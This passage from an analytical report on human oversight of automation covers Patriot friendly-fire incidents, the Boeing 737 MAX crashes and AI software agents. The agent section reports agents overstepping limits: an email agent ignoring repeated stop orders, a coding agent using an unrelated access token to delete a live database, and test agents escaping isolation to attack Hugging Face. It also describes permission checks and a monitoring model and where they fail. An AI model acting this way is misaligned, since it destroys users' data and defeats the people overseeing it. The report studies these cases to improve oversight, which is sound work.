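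An Army board of inquiry judged the tactical director more harshly. According to Hawley, it found there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and recommended a formal reprimand from a general. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F-18, since they had fired at what the system presented as a ballistic missile.

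The board was right that there was still time to intervene after the launch, because an operator can abort an interceptor in flight. An operator who sees an unintended launch also has a strong reason to question it. But the tactical director first had to realise that the order had caused a launch, then doubt the track, and then act before the interceptor arrived. If the track had been a real missile, aborting would have let it through. Outsiders will find it hard to judge what evidence was available, and for how many seconds, because the board's reports are classified.

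The board also criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard, which makes the reprimand look less fair. A person may still deserve blame for an error that poor training made likely, but a reprimand would not better prepare the next tactical director.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No further missiles came, so the rule did no harm. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

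### Hawley's diagnosis

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, and a senior member of the later investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom. Hawley answered that the problem began years before the crews sat down.

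Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking that people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and operator training did not cover it. Crews instead learned to trust the system without question. Like Hawley, the British board found this emphasis on trust.

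Training was short, and the Army shortened it further after 1991. Crews practised fixed routines, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and their units considered them ready for combat once they could perform those routines. Hawley compares such crews to the software because both are brittle when a situation does not fit the pattern. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and reassigned them early. Research he cites suggests that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent, and few stayed in the job that long.

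Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In the formula Koopman and Osyk use for test cars, this means the supervisor leaves 100% of dangerous failures uncorrected. Even in semi-automatic mode, a crew that approves everything the computer proposes prevents no mistakes and only delays the shot. Hawley is therefore critical of the official requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience could mean no more than a "warm body" at the controls.

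The shootdowns support this diagnosis but do not show how much training would have helped. The Defense Science Board's first explanation was the encrypted IFF system, which "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. An expert crew might have been more suspicious of the Tornado's symbol, but it would still have lacked its communications equipment, which was in transit. Nobody has published how often Patriot crews correctly overruled the computer.

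Hawley is less sure how to fix the problem than what went wrong. In 2017 he wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for a person supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that it might be unreasonable to expect people to supervise one reliably.

### What the Army changed

The Army added further oversight of engagement decisions and began training crews on incidents like those in Iraq. Instructors taught them to question the computer's classifications, and Hawley thinks the most important change was the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. The Army also no longer considered two people in a van sufficient for making firing decisions, so it tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, where a larger team with a better view of the airspace would make them.

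In the first big test, the Army tried the new centre together with software meant to correct Patriot's faults in Iraq. The results were discouraging. Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the expected level of performance, so the Army could not tell how well the new arrangement would work with skilled crews. The test showed that such crews were still needed despite the better software. The Army's evaluators similarly concluded that operating the upgraded Patriot required more than the Army's training standard provided.

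Hawley's team then worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a better way to train. Experienced operators taught a Patriot unit through deliberate practice, a method that uses demanding exercises to target particular skills. The team judged the results positive. The Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

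In 2017 Hawley still thought the reforms had fallen short. The Army had added new material to old courses without making them much longer, and crews still changed jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. His view is that of a participant whose main recommendations the Army had not adopted, and he gives no incident rates. But the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whom Hawley quoted in 2011, had found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

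### The case for automatic fire

Hawley still does not oppose automatic fire. He argues that many ballistic missiles arriving at once could overwhelm operators who must approve each shot. Suppose twelve missiles appear together, Patriot must engage each one within a minute, and a crew needs 10 seconds to approve each shot. The crew can approve only six shots, so the other six missiles get through even if every decision is correct. Training might shorten the decision time, but the crew would have to cut it to five seconds to keep up.

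Too little trust has the same effect in automatic mode. Hawley warns that operators who watch "too closely on the loop" and keep intervening leave the system too little freedom to deal with an attack. An unnecessary halt during a missile attack can cost more lives than a mistaken shot.

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight definite interceptions and one probable one, and the Iraqi missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. They were slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets in some respects, but crews who trusted the computer and fired quickly made the right decision in all nine cases.

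Whether that trust matched the system's reliability depends on the type of threat. Of the ten tracks that US units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. If each interception prevented a strike, firing at all ten was better than firing at none unless one mistaken shot was more than nine times as bad as one missile getting through. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it gives no reason to trust Patriot's anti-radiation missile classifications as much as its ballistic missile ones. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major actions, and they needed it most when the system classified a track as an anti-radiation missile.

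People without such a computer also misidentify targets. In a third friendly-fire incident of the 2003 campaign, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

Something similar seems to have happened over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and early rumours were of a ground-based system. But within days, unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* and TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). The TWZ article relayed a report that a single jet had launched three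 missiles.

Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) later stated this as fact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the cause only as friendly fire, and in December the Associated Press still referred to Kuwaiti air defences. The best available evidence therefore points to a pilot rather than Patriot. If so, the incident is not evidence of how well people supervise automatic fire, although it again shows that a person controlling a weapon can misidentify the target.

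### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy has used automation differently in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, by letting crews adjust how much the automation does to suit the situation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot and Aegis as a case study in how an organisation's policies and procedures contribute to automation bias. The Army's planned Fire Coordination Center resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, where a team shares the work that two people did in a Patriot van.

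An adjustable system lets people make some decisions before a target appears, while they still have time to discuss them. A crew could, for example, allow automatic fire at fast ballistic missiles but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. In Kuwait, such a setting might have protected the Tornado if the crew had used the approval step to seek new evidence instead of simply approving the shot.

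But someone has to choose the settings well, and everyone has to remember them. The officer who gave the order that destroyed the F-18 had lost track of a single mode, and a crew has more to keep track of when the system has more settings.

The Navy's record shows that Aegis does not solve the problem by itself. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley lists this accident among the warnings that Patriot's developers ignored. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the error.

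## The Boeing 737 MAX: trained pilots with cutout switches

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were caused in part by the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), simple flight-control software rather than AI, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reading passed a limit. The crashes are relevant to human oversight of AI because professional pilots sat within reach of switches that could disable MCAS, and Boeing had certified the aircraft on the assumption that pilots would counter a malfunction within seconds. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

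### What MCAS did

An airliner's tail carries a small horizontal wing called the stabiliser. Pilots adjust its angle, or *trim* it, so the aircraft holds its course without anyone pulling or pushing on the control column. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabiliser. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, adds that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

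MCAS worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could tilt it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also moved the stabiliser back. But using those switches reset MCAS, and if the reading was still too high five seconds later, it started again.

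With a sound sensor, the reading fell as the nose came down, and MCAS then returned the stabiliser to its original position. A faulty sensor could go on reading high whatever the aircraft did. In that case a brief correction was worse than none, because a crew that never touched the trim switches would have faced only one movement of 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could tilt at most 4.2 degrees nose-down. A crew that gave the trim switch a single tap after the first movement could therefore lose the whole range in about

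*2.5 / 0.27 + 5 + 1.7 / 0.27 ≈ 21 seconds*

People who tested the failure in a simulator gave a longer figure, putting the point of no return at three activations over 40 seconds, according to The New Daily's *Latest testing of troubled Boeing jet finds pilots have 40 seconds* (2019).

### How the cutout switches worked

Two switches on the control stand, labelled STAB TRIM CUTOUT, disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the trim switches on the control wheels, which used the same motor, so the crew had to move the stabiliser by turning a trim wheel by hand.

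The order of the steps therefore mattered. A crew that trimmed the stabiliser back electrically before cutting the motor was close to a safe state, but if they cut the motor first, they had to remove by hand whatever tilt MCAS had added.

Pilots learned to use the switches for a *runaway stabiliser*, in which the motor keeps running without a command. Pulling back on the control column, a pilot's natural response to a dropping nose, normally interrupted electric nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled this feature for whenever MCAS was operating, so pulling back no longer stopped the trim that was pushing the nose down.

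### The four-second assumption

KNKT cites US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that allows a pilot at least one second to recognise a failure. In a climb or in level flight, it allows at least three more seconds before the pilot starts to recover, for a total of at least four. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing also decided that pilots could react to an MCAS malfunction in four seconds or less.

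A test with a built-in delay shows that the aircraft is recoverable if the crew responds after four seconds, but not that crews will respond that soon. Boeing's safety assessment depended on both, because Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly trim away any unwanted movement. It treated the cutout switches as available but not required.

This assumption helped Boeing classify an MCAS malfunction as "major", and the classification determined how often the malfunction could be allowed to happen.

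| Severity of failure | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

One sensor was reliable enough for a failure classed as major. KNKT estimated from the young MAX fleet that a sensor failed about once in a million hours, ten times too often for a hazardous failure, but that estimate rests on a single failure. The wider 737 record shows a lower rate, with 25 false stall warnings, mostly from these sensors, in 240 million flight hours. That is about one in 10 million, which is roughly the limit for a hazardous failure but still 100 times too frequent for a catastrophic one. Assuming a slower pilot response could therefore have forced Boeing to use both sensors.

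Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer than the assumed four seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test early in the programme in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic". According to the official findings quoted by Aviation Week, several employees knew of this and did not tell the FAA. One test does not establish 10 seconds as a threshold, but the result should have cast doubt on the four-second assumption, because a test pilot in a simulator has more reason than an airline pilot to expect a failure.

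Pilots' response time became more important in 2016, when Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speed from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The stabiliser would have reached the old limit within three seconds, before a pilot with a four-second response had acted. Under the new limit, it would be about 1.1 degrees out of place if the pilot trimmed after four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. The JATR (2019), a review by several countries' aviation authorities, said the change turned a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one.

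Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement in the simulator for its hazard assessment. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct the trim after each one. The simulator tests also left out the cause of the malfunction. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing only moved the stabiliser, so the pilots never faced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

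### Three flights

The same fault occurred on three flights. The first two were on the same aircraft, whose replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Stall warning, speed and altitude disagreements, control-pressure light | Same as on flight 043 | Stall warning, speed and altitude disagreements, master caution |
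| First MCAS movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Activations before the crew used the cutout switches | 12 | More than 20, switches never used | 2 |
| Time from first activation to cutout | 3 min 40 s | – | Probably under a minute |
| Trimming by hand afterwards | Worked | – | Did not work |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed 9 min 20 s after first activation | Crashed about 6 min after take-off |

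On flight 043, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the *stick shaker* started at lift-off and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. This device rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. An engineer had told the captain that the sensor was new. The captain compared the displays, found his own wrong and gave control to the first officer. As he reached for a checklist, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain noticed the stabiliser was moving by itself and switched off its motor. A few minutes later he switched it back on, but the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he switched it off for good.

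KNKT credits the captain with deciding to use the switches, but the third pilot could watch the flight path while the other two were busy, and he helped monitor the rest of the flight. During the 3 minutes 40 seconds before the cutout, the crew had kept trimming against MCAS, so the stabiliser was in a position they could manage by hand.

After landing, somebody returned the switches to normal. The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker or the use of the switches. Engineers cleaned the air-pressure system and released the aircraft. The crew of flight 610 therefore took off the next morning without knowing what had gone wrong or what had fixed it.

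On flight 610, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. Within 40 seconds, the first officer had called out disagreements between the speed readings and between the altitude readings. The captain asked him to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. He did not do so, and did not begin reading the checklist for more than three and a half minutes. MCAS first activated two minutes into the flight, when the flaps were fully retracted. The captain pulled on the column within two seconds, but did not use electric trim until MCAS had finished moving the stabiliser, which took ten seconds.

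The crew extended the flaps again for a while, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes, and the crew trimmed against every one. The captain then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. In the following minute, MCAS pushed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it back for only 10. The force on his column reached 103 pounds (about 46 kilograms), well above the certification limit of 75 pounds. The flight recording ended one minute after he said he had control.

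The Ethiopian crew had more information. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered changes to the MAX flight manual, adding the symptoms of a faulty sensor and an instruction to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

On flight 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain partly trimmed it back. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. He reversed the second movement but not what remained of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

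The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back. They tried to trim by hand, but it did not work, according to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary report. The usual explanation is that at high speed the air pressed too hard on the tilted stabiliser for them to turn the trim wheel. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests one of the pilots had switched the motor back on. The inputs were too short to restore the trim, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

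The flight recorder shows four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabiliser. One command presumably had no effect because the crew had switched off the stabiliser's motor. If so, the emergency switch worked as designed, but the crew used it before they had corrected the earlier nose-down movement.

### Why the crews did not find the cause sooner

One faulty sensor produced a false stall warning, conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and a warning light. None of these indicated a problem with the stabiliser. The airspeed alert led the crew of flight 610 to a checklist that could not stop MCAS, and the first officer was still working through it while the captain trimmed. An AOA DISAGREE message would have pointed to the sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen.

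The malfunction also looked different from the runaway that pilots had learned to recognise. MCAS stopped when the pilots used the trim switches, then started again five seconds later. An older function of the 737, the speed trim system, also moves the stabiliser by itself in normal flight, and the captain of flight 043 later reported that this system had been running the wrong way. The noise of the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel spinning beside the pilots.

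Neither Lion Air crew could have recognised MCAS, because the manuals and training did not mention it. In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving it out and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal flight, and that existing procedures covered any failure. KNKT concluded that the omission made the fault harder to diagnose. The Ethiopian crew, flying after the FAA's directive, used the switches after two activations rather than twelve. This supports KNKT's conclusion, but it is only a single comparison.

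KNKT found that both Lion Air crews pulled on the column within two or three seconds, faster than Boeing assumed. But like drivers who grab the wheel before they understand the traffic, they took far longer to work out what was happening.

The pilots also had no fixed deadline, because each full trim correction gained them a few more seconds and each partial one lost some. On flight 610 the captain kept the aircraft flying for more than eight minutes after the first activation, but the first officer lost control in one minute.

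### Whether better-trained crews would have coped

The day before the first crash, another crew had kept the same faulty aircraft in the air for an hour and a half. Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired US accident investigator and former airline pilot, who wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not.

KNKT's report partly supports this argument. The first officer's training records mentioned difficulty in handling the aircraft and choosing the right checklist, and the captain's records mentioned a need to improve his teamwork. A more capable first officer might have kept trimming as the captain had. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that Boeing's part was only the start of the chain of events.

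The dispute over the Ethiopian crash is sharper. The Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS and the faulty sensor reading as the probable cause. Flightradar24 reports that the American and French investigators both took the highly unusual step of publishing their own comments. The American agency, the NTSB (2022), published its comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out.

Better training would probably have improved the crews' chances on both flights, and pilots can also practise dealing with surprise. But this does little to justify the certification, because US rules require that pilots can counter such a failure without exceptional skill. The crew that landed safely was hardly typical, since it had a third pilot and a captain who knew about the new sensor, and it still needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem.

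According to the NTSB, the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed. If nine crews in ten behaved as assumed, the chance that three crews in a row would not is

*0.1³ = 1 in 1,000*

The calculation treats the crews as independent, although two worked for the same airline. It would also be misleading if other MAX crews had quietly dealt with the same fault, but flight 043 is the only MAX flight on Boeing's list of stick-shaker events from 2001 to 2018. The assumption was probably wrong for many ordinary crews, not just weak ones.

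### What the NTSB recommended and what changed

In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing to redo the MAX safety assessments that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, this time accounting for every alarm a failure might set off, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond that way. The NTSB wanted the same review for all other airliners certified in the United States, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

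It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond and to add those methods to its certification rules. The remaining recommendations were that the FAA set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alarms sound together, and then require manufacturers to install these systems.

The NTSB was sensible not to propose a new number of seconds to replace the old one, because the right figure depends on the failure and on what else is happening in the cockpit. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

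The FAA prohibited MAX flights after the Ethiopian crash, and the worldwide grounding lasted about 20 months. In that time, Boeing changed MCAS so that a late response from pilots would do less harm. Boeing says MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022) found the new design compliant and safe for a return to service.

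These changes make safety depend less on how quickly pilots react. A crew that takes three minutes to identify the fault should still have a controllable aircraft, because the stabilizer movements can no longer accumulate.

As with MCAS, Boeing had rated the severity of another fault too low. This fault, which the FAA examined during the grounding, could also move the aircraft's controls without a command. The Air Current reports that Boeing had rated it "major" and that the FAA rated it "catastrophic", two steps higher. One person familiar with the matter doubted that an average airline pilot would know what to do. The FAA required Boeing to fix the fault before the agency would fully assess the MAX for a return to service.

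## AI software agents that act faster than their users can stop them

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. They can issue thousands of commands in a few days, and a single command can delete a company's records in less time than a person needs to read the command. By comparison, the stabiliser of a 737 takes several seconds to move, which gave the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews some time to correct it.

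### How an agent turns text into action

A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to a program that treats some of that text as commands. The user describes a task, and the model writes a command, for example to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops the program.

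Some commands run on the user's own computer. Others go over the internet to another company's API (application programming interface), which lets programs send each other requests. The company usually can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a request. Its computers check the access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and carry out any request the token permits.

Many of these actions are hard to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes anything meant to send content to outsiders. When one author reviewed 148 of these draft labels with an AI's help, he rated half the tools the same as the draft and almost all the others as less reversible.

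A supervisor on the loop may see no sign of danger before the harmful command itself, and it may be too late to intervene as soon as that command runs. The supervisor has a realistic chance of intervening only when the harm builds up over many commands.

### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work around the clock. It ran on a Mac mini at her home or office and had access to her email. According to the posts and screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

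A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task produces more than that, the agent's software performs *compaction*, replacing older parts of the record with a shorter summary. Yue wrote that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction to wait. As a result, she went from being in the loop to being on the loop without any notice.

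At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and ended it there. She had recognised the problem within about a minute, and most of her delay came from using a control that didn't work.

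A stop message sent to an agent depends on the agent to carry it out, so it is not an emergency switch. The software may hold the message until the current run of commands is over. When the message reaches the model, it is one more piece of text among the instructions, emails and results that already shape the model's output. Ending the program on the computer stops the agent whatever the model produces.

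OpenClaw may have had a better stop command than Yue realised. PC Gamer quotes a reply to her post saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. If so, that exact message would have worked, but "Stop don't do anything" did not. A user in a hurry should not have to remember the difference, and a labelled button on the phone would avoid the problem.

The evidence for this incident comes from Yue. PC Gamer raised the possibility that it wasn't real, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as something she reported, though her explanation fits how agents handle long tasks. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Those weeks gave her good reason to trust the agent with a small inbox, but she could not have seen a failure that only a large one triggers.

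### How PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a *staging environment*, a version of the system for testing, when it found that its login details didn't match. It then took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

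Railway confirmed the command and the use of the token in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could delete anything. It gave access to the whole account, the broadest permission Railway offers. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

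Railway also let API requests delete a volume at once, whereas someone who deleted a volume on its website had to confirm the deletion and could reverse it for 48 hours. The API documentation mentioned the immediate deletion. A Railway employee pointed this out in the help thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April.

Nobody was in a position to intervene. Crane describes no request for approval, and even someone watching the screen would have struggled to react in time, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Nine seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the driving experiments, but those drivers could see the obstacle. Crane does not say what the nine seconds cover. If they include the search for a token, a supervisor might have had a few seconds to react to the search. Once Railway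 had accepted the request, stopping the agent would have achieved nothing.

It is less clear why the agent deleted the volume. Crane asked it afterwards and published its answer, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. But when a language model is asked to explain itself, it produces a plausible account from the conversation so far, which may not describe what led to the command. Crane confirms that the project had rules against destructive commands. Like Yue's request to wait, they were only text in the model's input. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

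Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so they appeared to be gone too. Crane restored PocketOS from a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

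Railway recovered all of the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The agent had therefore cut the customer off from them without destroying every copy.

### Hugging Face and the 700 agents

PocketOS lost its data to one command from one agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

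The recovered records begin on 9 July, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, a Saturday, and the company cut off their access on Monday. Over about four and a half days they carried out some 17,600 actions, or one every

*4.5 × 86,400 / 17,600 ≈ 22 seconds*

A person could not have checked each of these actions around the clock. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with noticing the intrusion. The company's staff then shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

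Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether OpenAI was affected. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, after asking Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learning that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. The discovery came a week after Hugging Face cut off access and 11 days after the first recorded action.

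Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems. In Willison's timeline, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's computers continued for six more days, until 19 July. A company that runs hundreds of connected agents therefore first has to know that its agents are causing the trouble, and then needs a way to stop all of them.

### How closely people supervise their agents

Coding agents traditionally ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, found that users approve almost every request. It reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

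A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement among Mackworth's watchers but starts from a far worse level.

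The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting a real database. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the study compared the testers with a product the company was about to make the default. Still, real users would have to be far more motivated than the testers to turn a 13.6% detection rate into a reliable safeguard.

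Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also found weak supervision. In the study, 113 people supervised the same simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond the assigned task. According to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of the excessive actions than asking them about each action or having a model decide which actions to ask about. Participants explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when they came up.

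Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers check agents' actions much more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

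In the same survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved actions without close review. Code review would not have protected PocketOS, because deleting a database leaves no trace in the finished code. The survey answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

With experience, many users stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Watching works when an agent is gradually taking the wrong approach to a program, but not when it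 runs a single irreversible command.

### Automated checks in place of constant approval

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission requests in Claude Code with an automated check, which it calls auto mode. Before a potentially harmful command runs, a second model checks it. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. If it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person again.

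In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. For commands like these, having a tired person confirm the machine's decision therefore adds almost no protection.

The check does less well on real mistakes. It let through 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up some work as permission to erase its history. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands.

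Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode could be a step backwards for people who examine every command, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Few users seem to review that carefully, so auto mode's check is probably an improvement for most. The check might also have helped PocketOS, which used a different company's tool, because it is meant to block agents from hunting for other access tokens after a failed login.

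### What 1,213 incidents show about stopping AI

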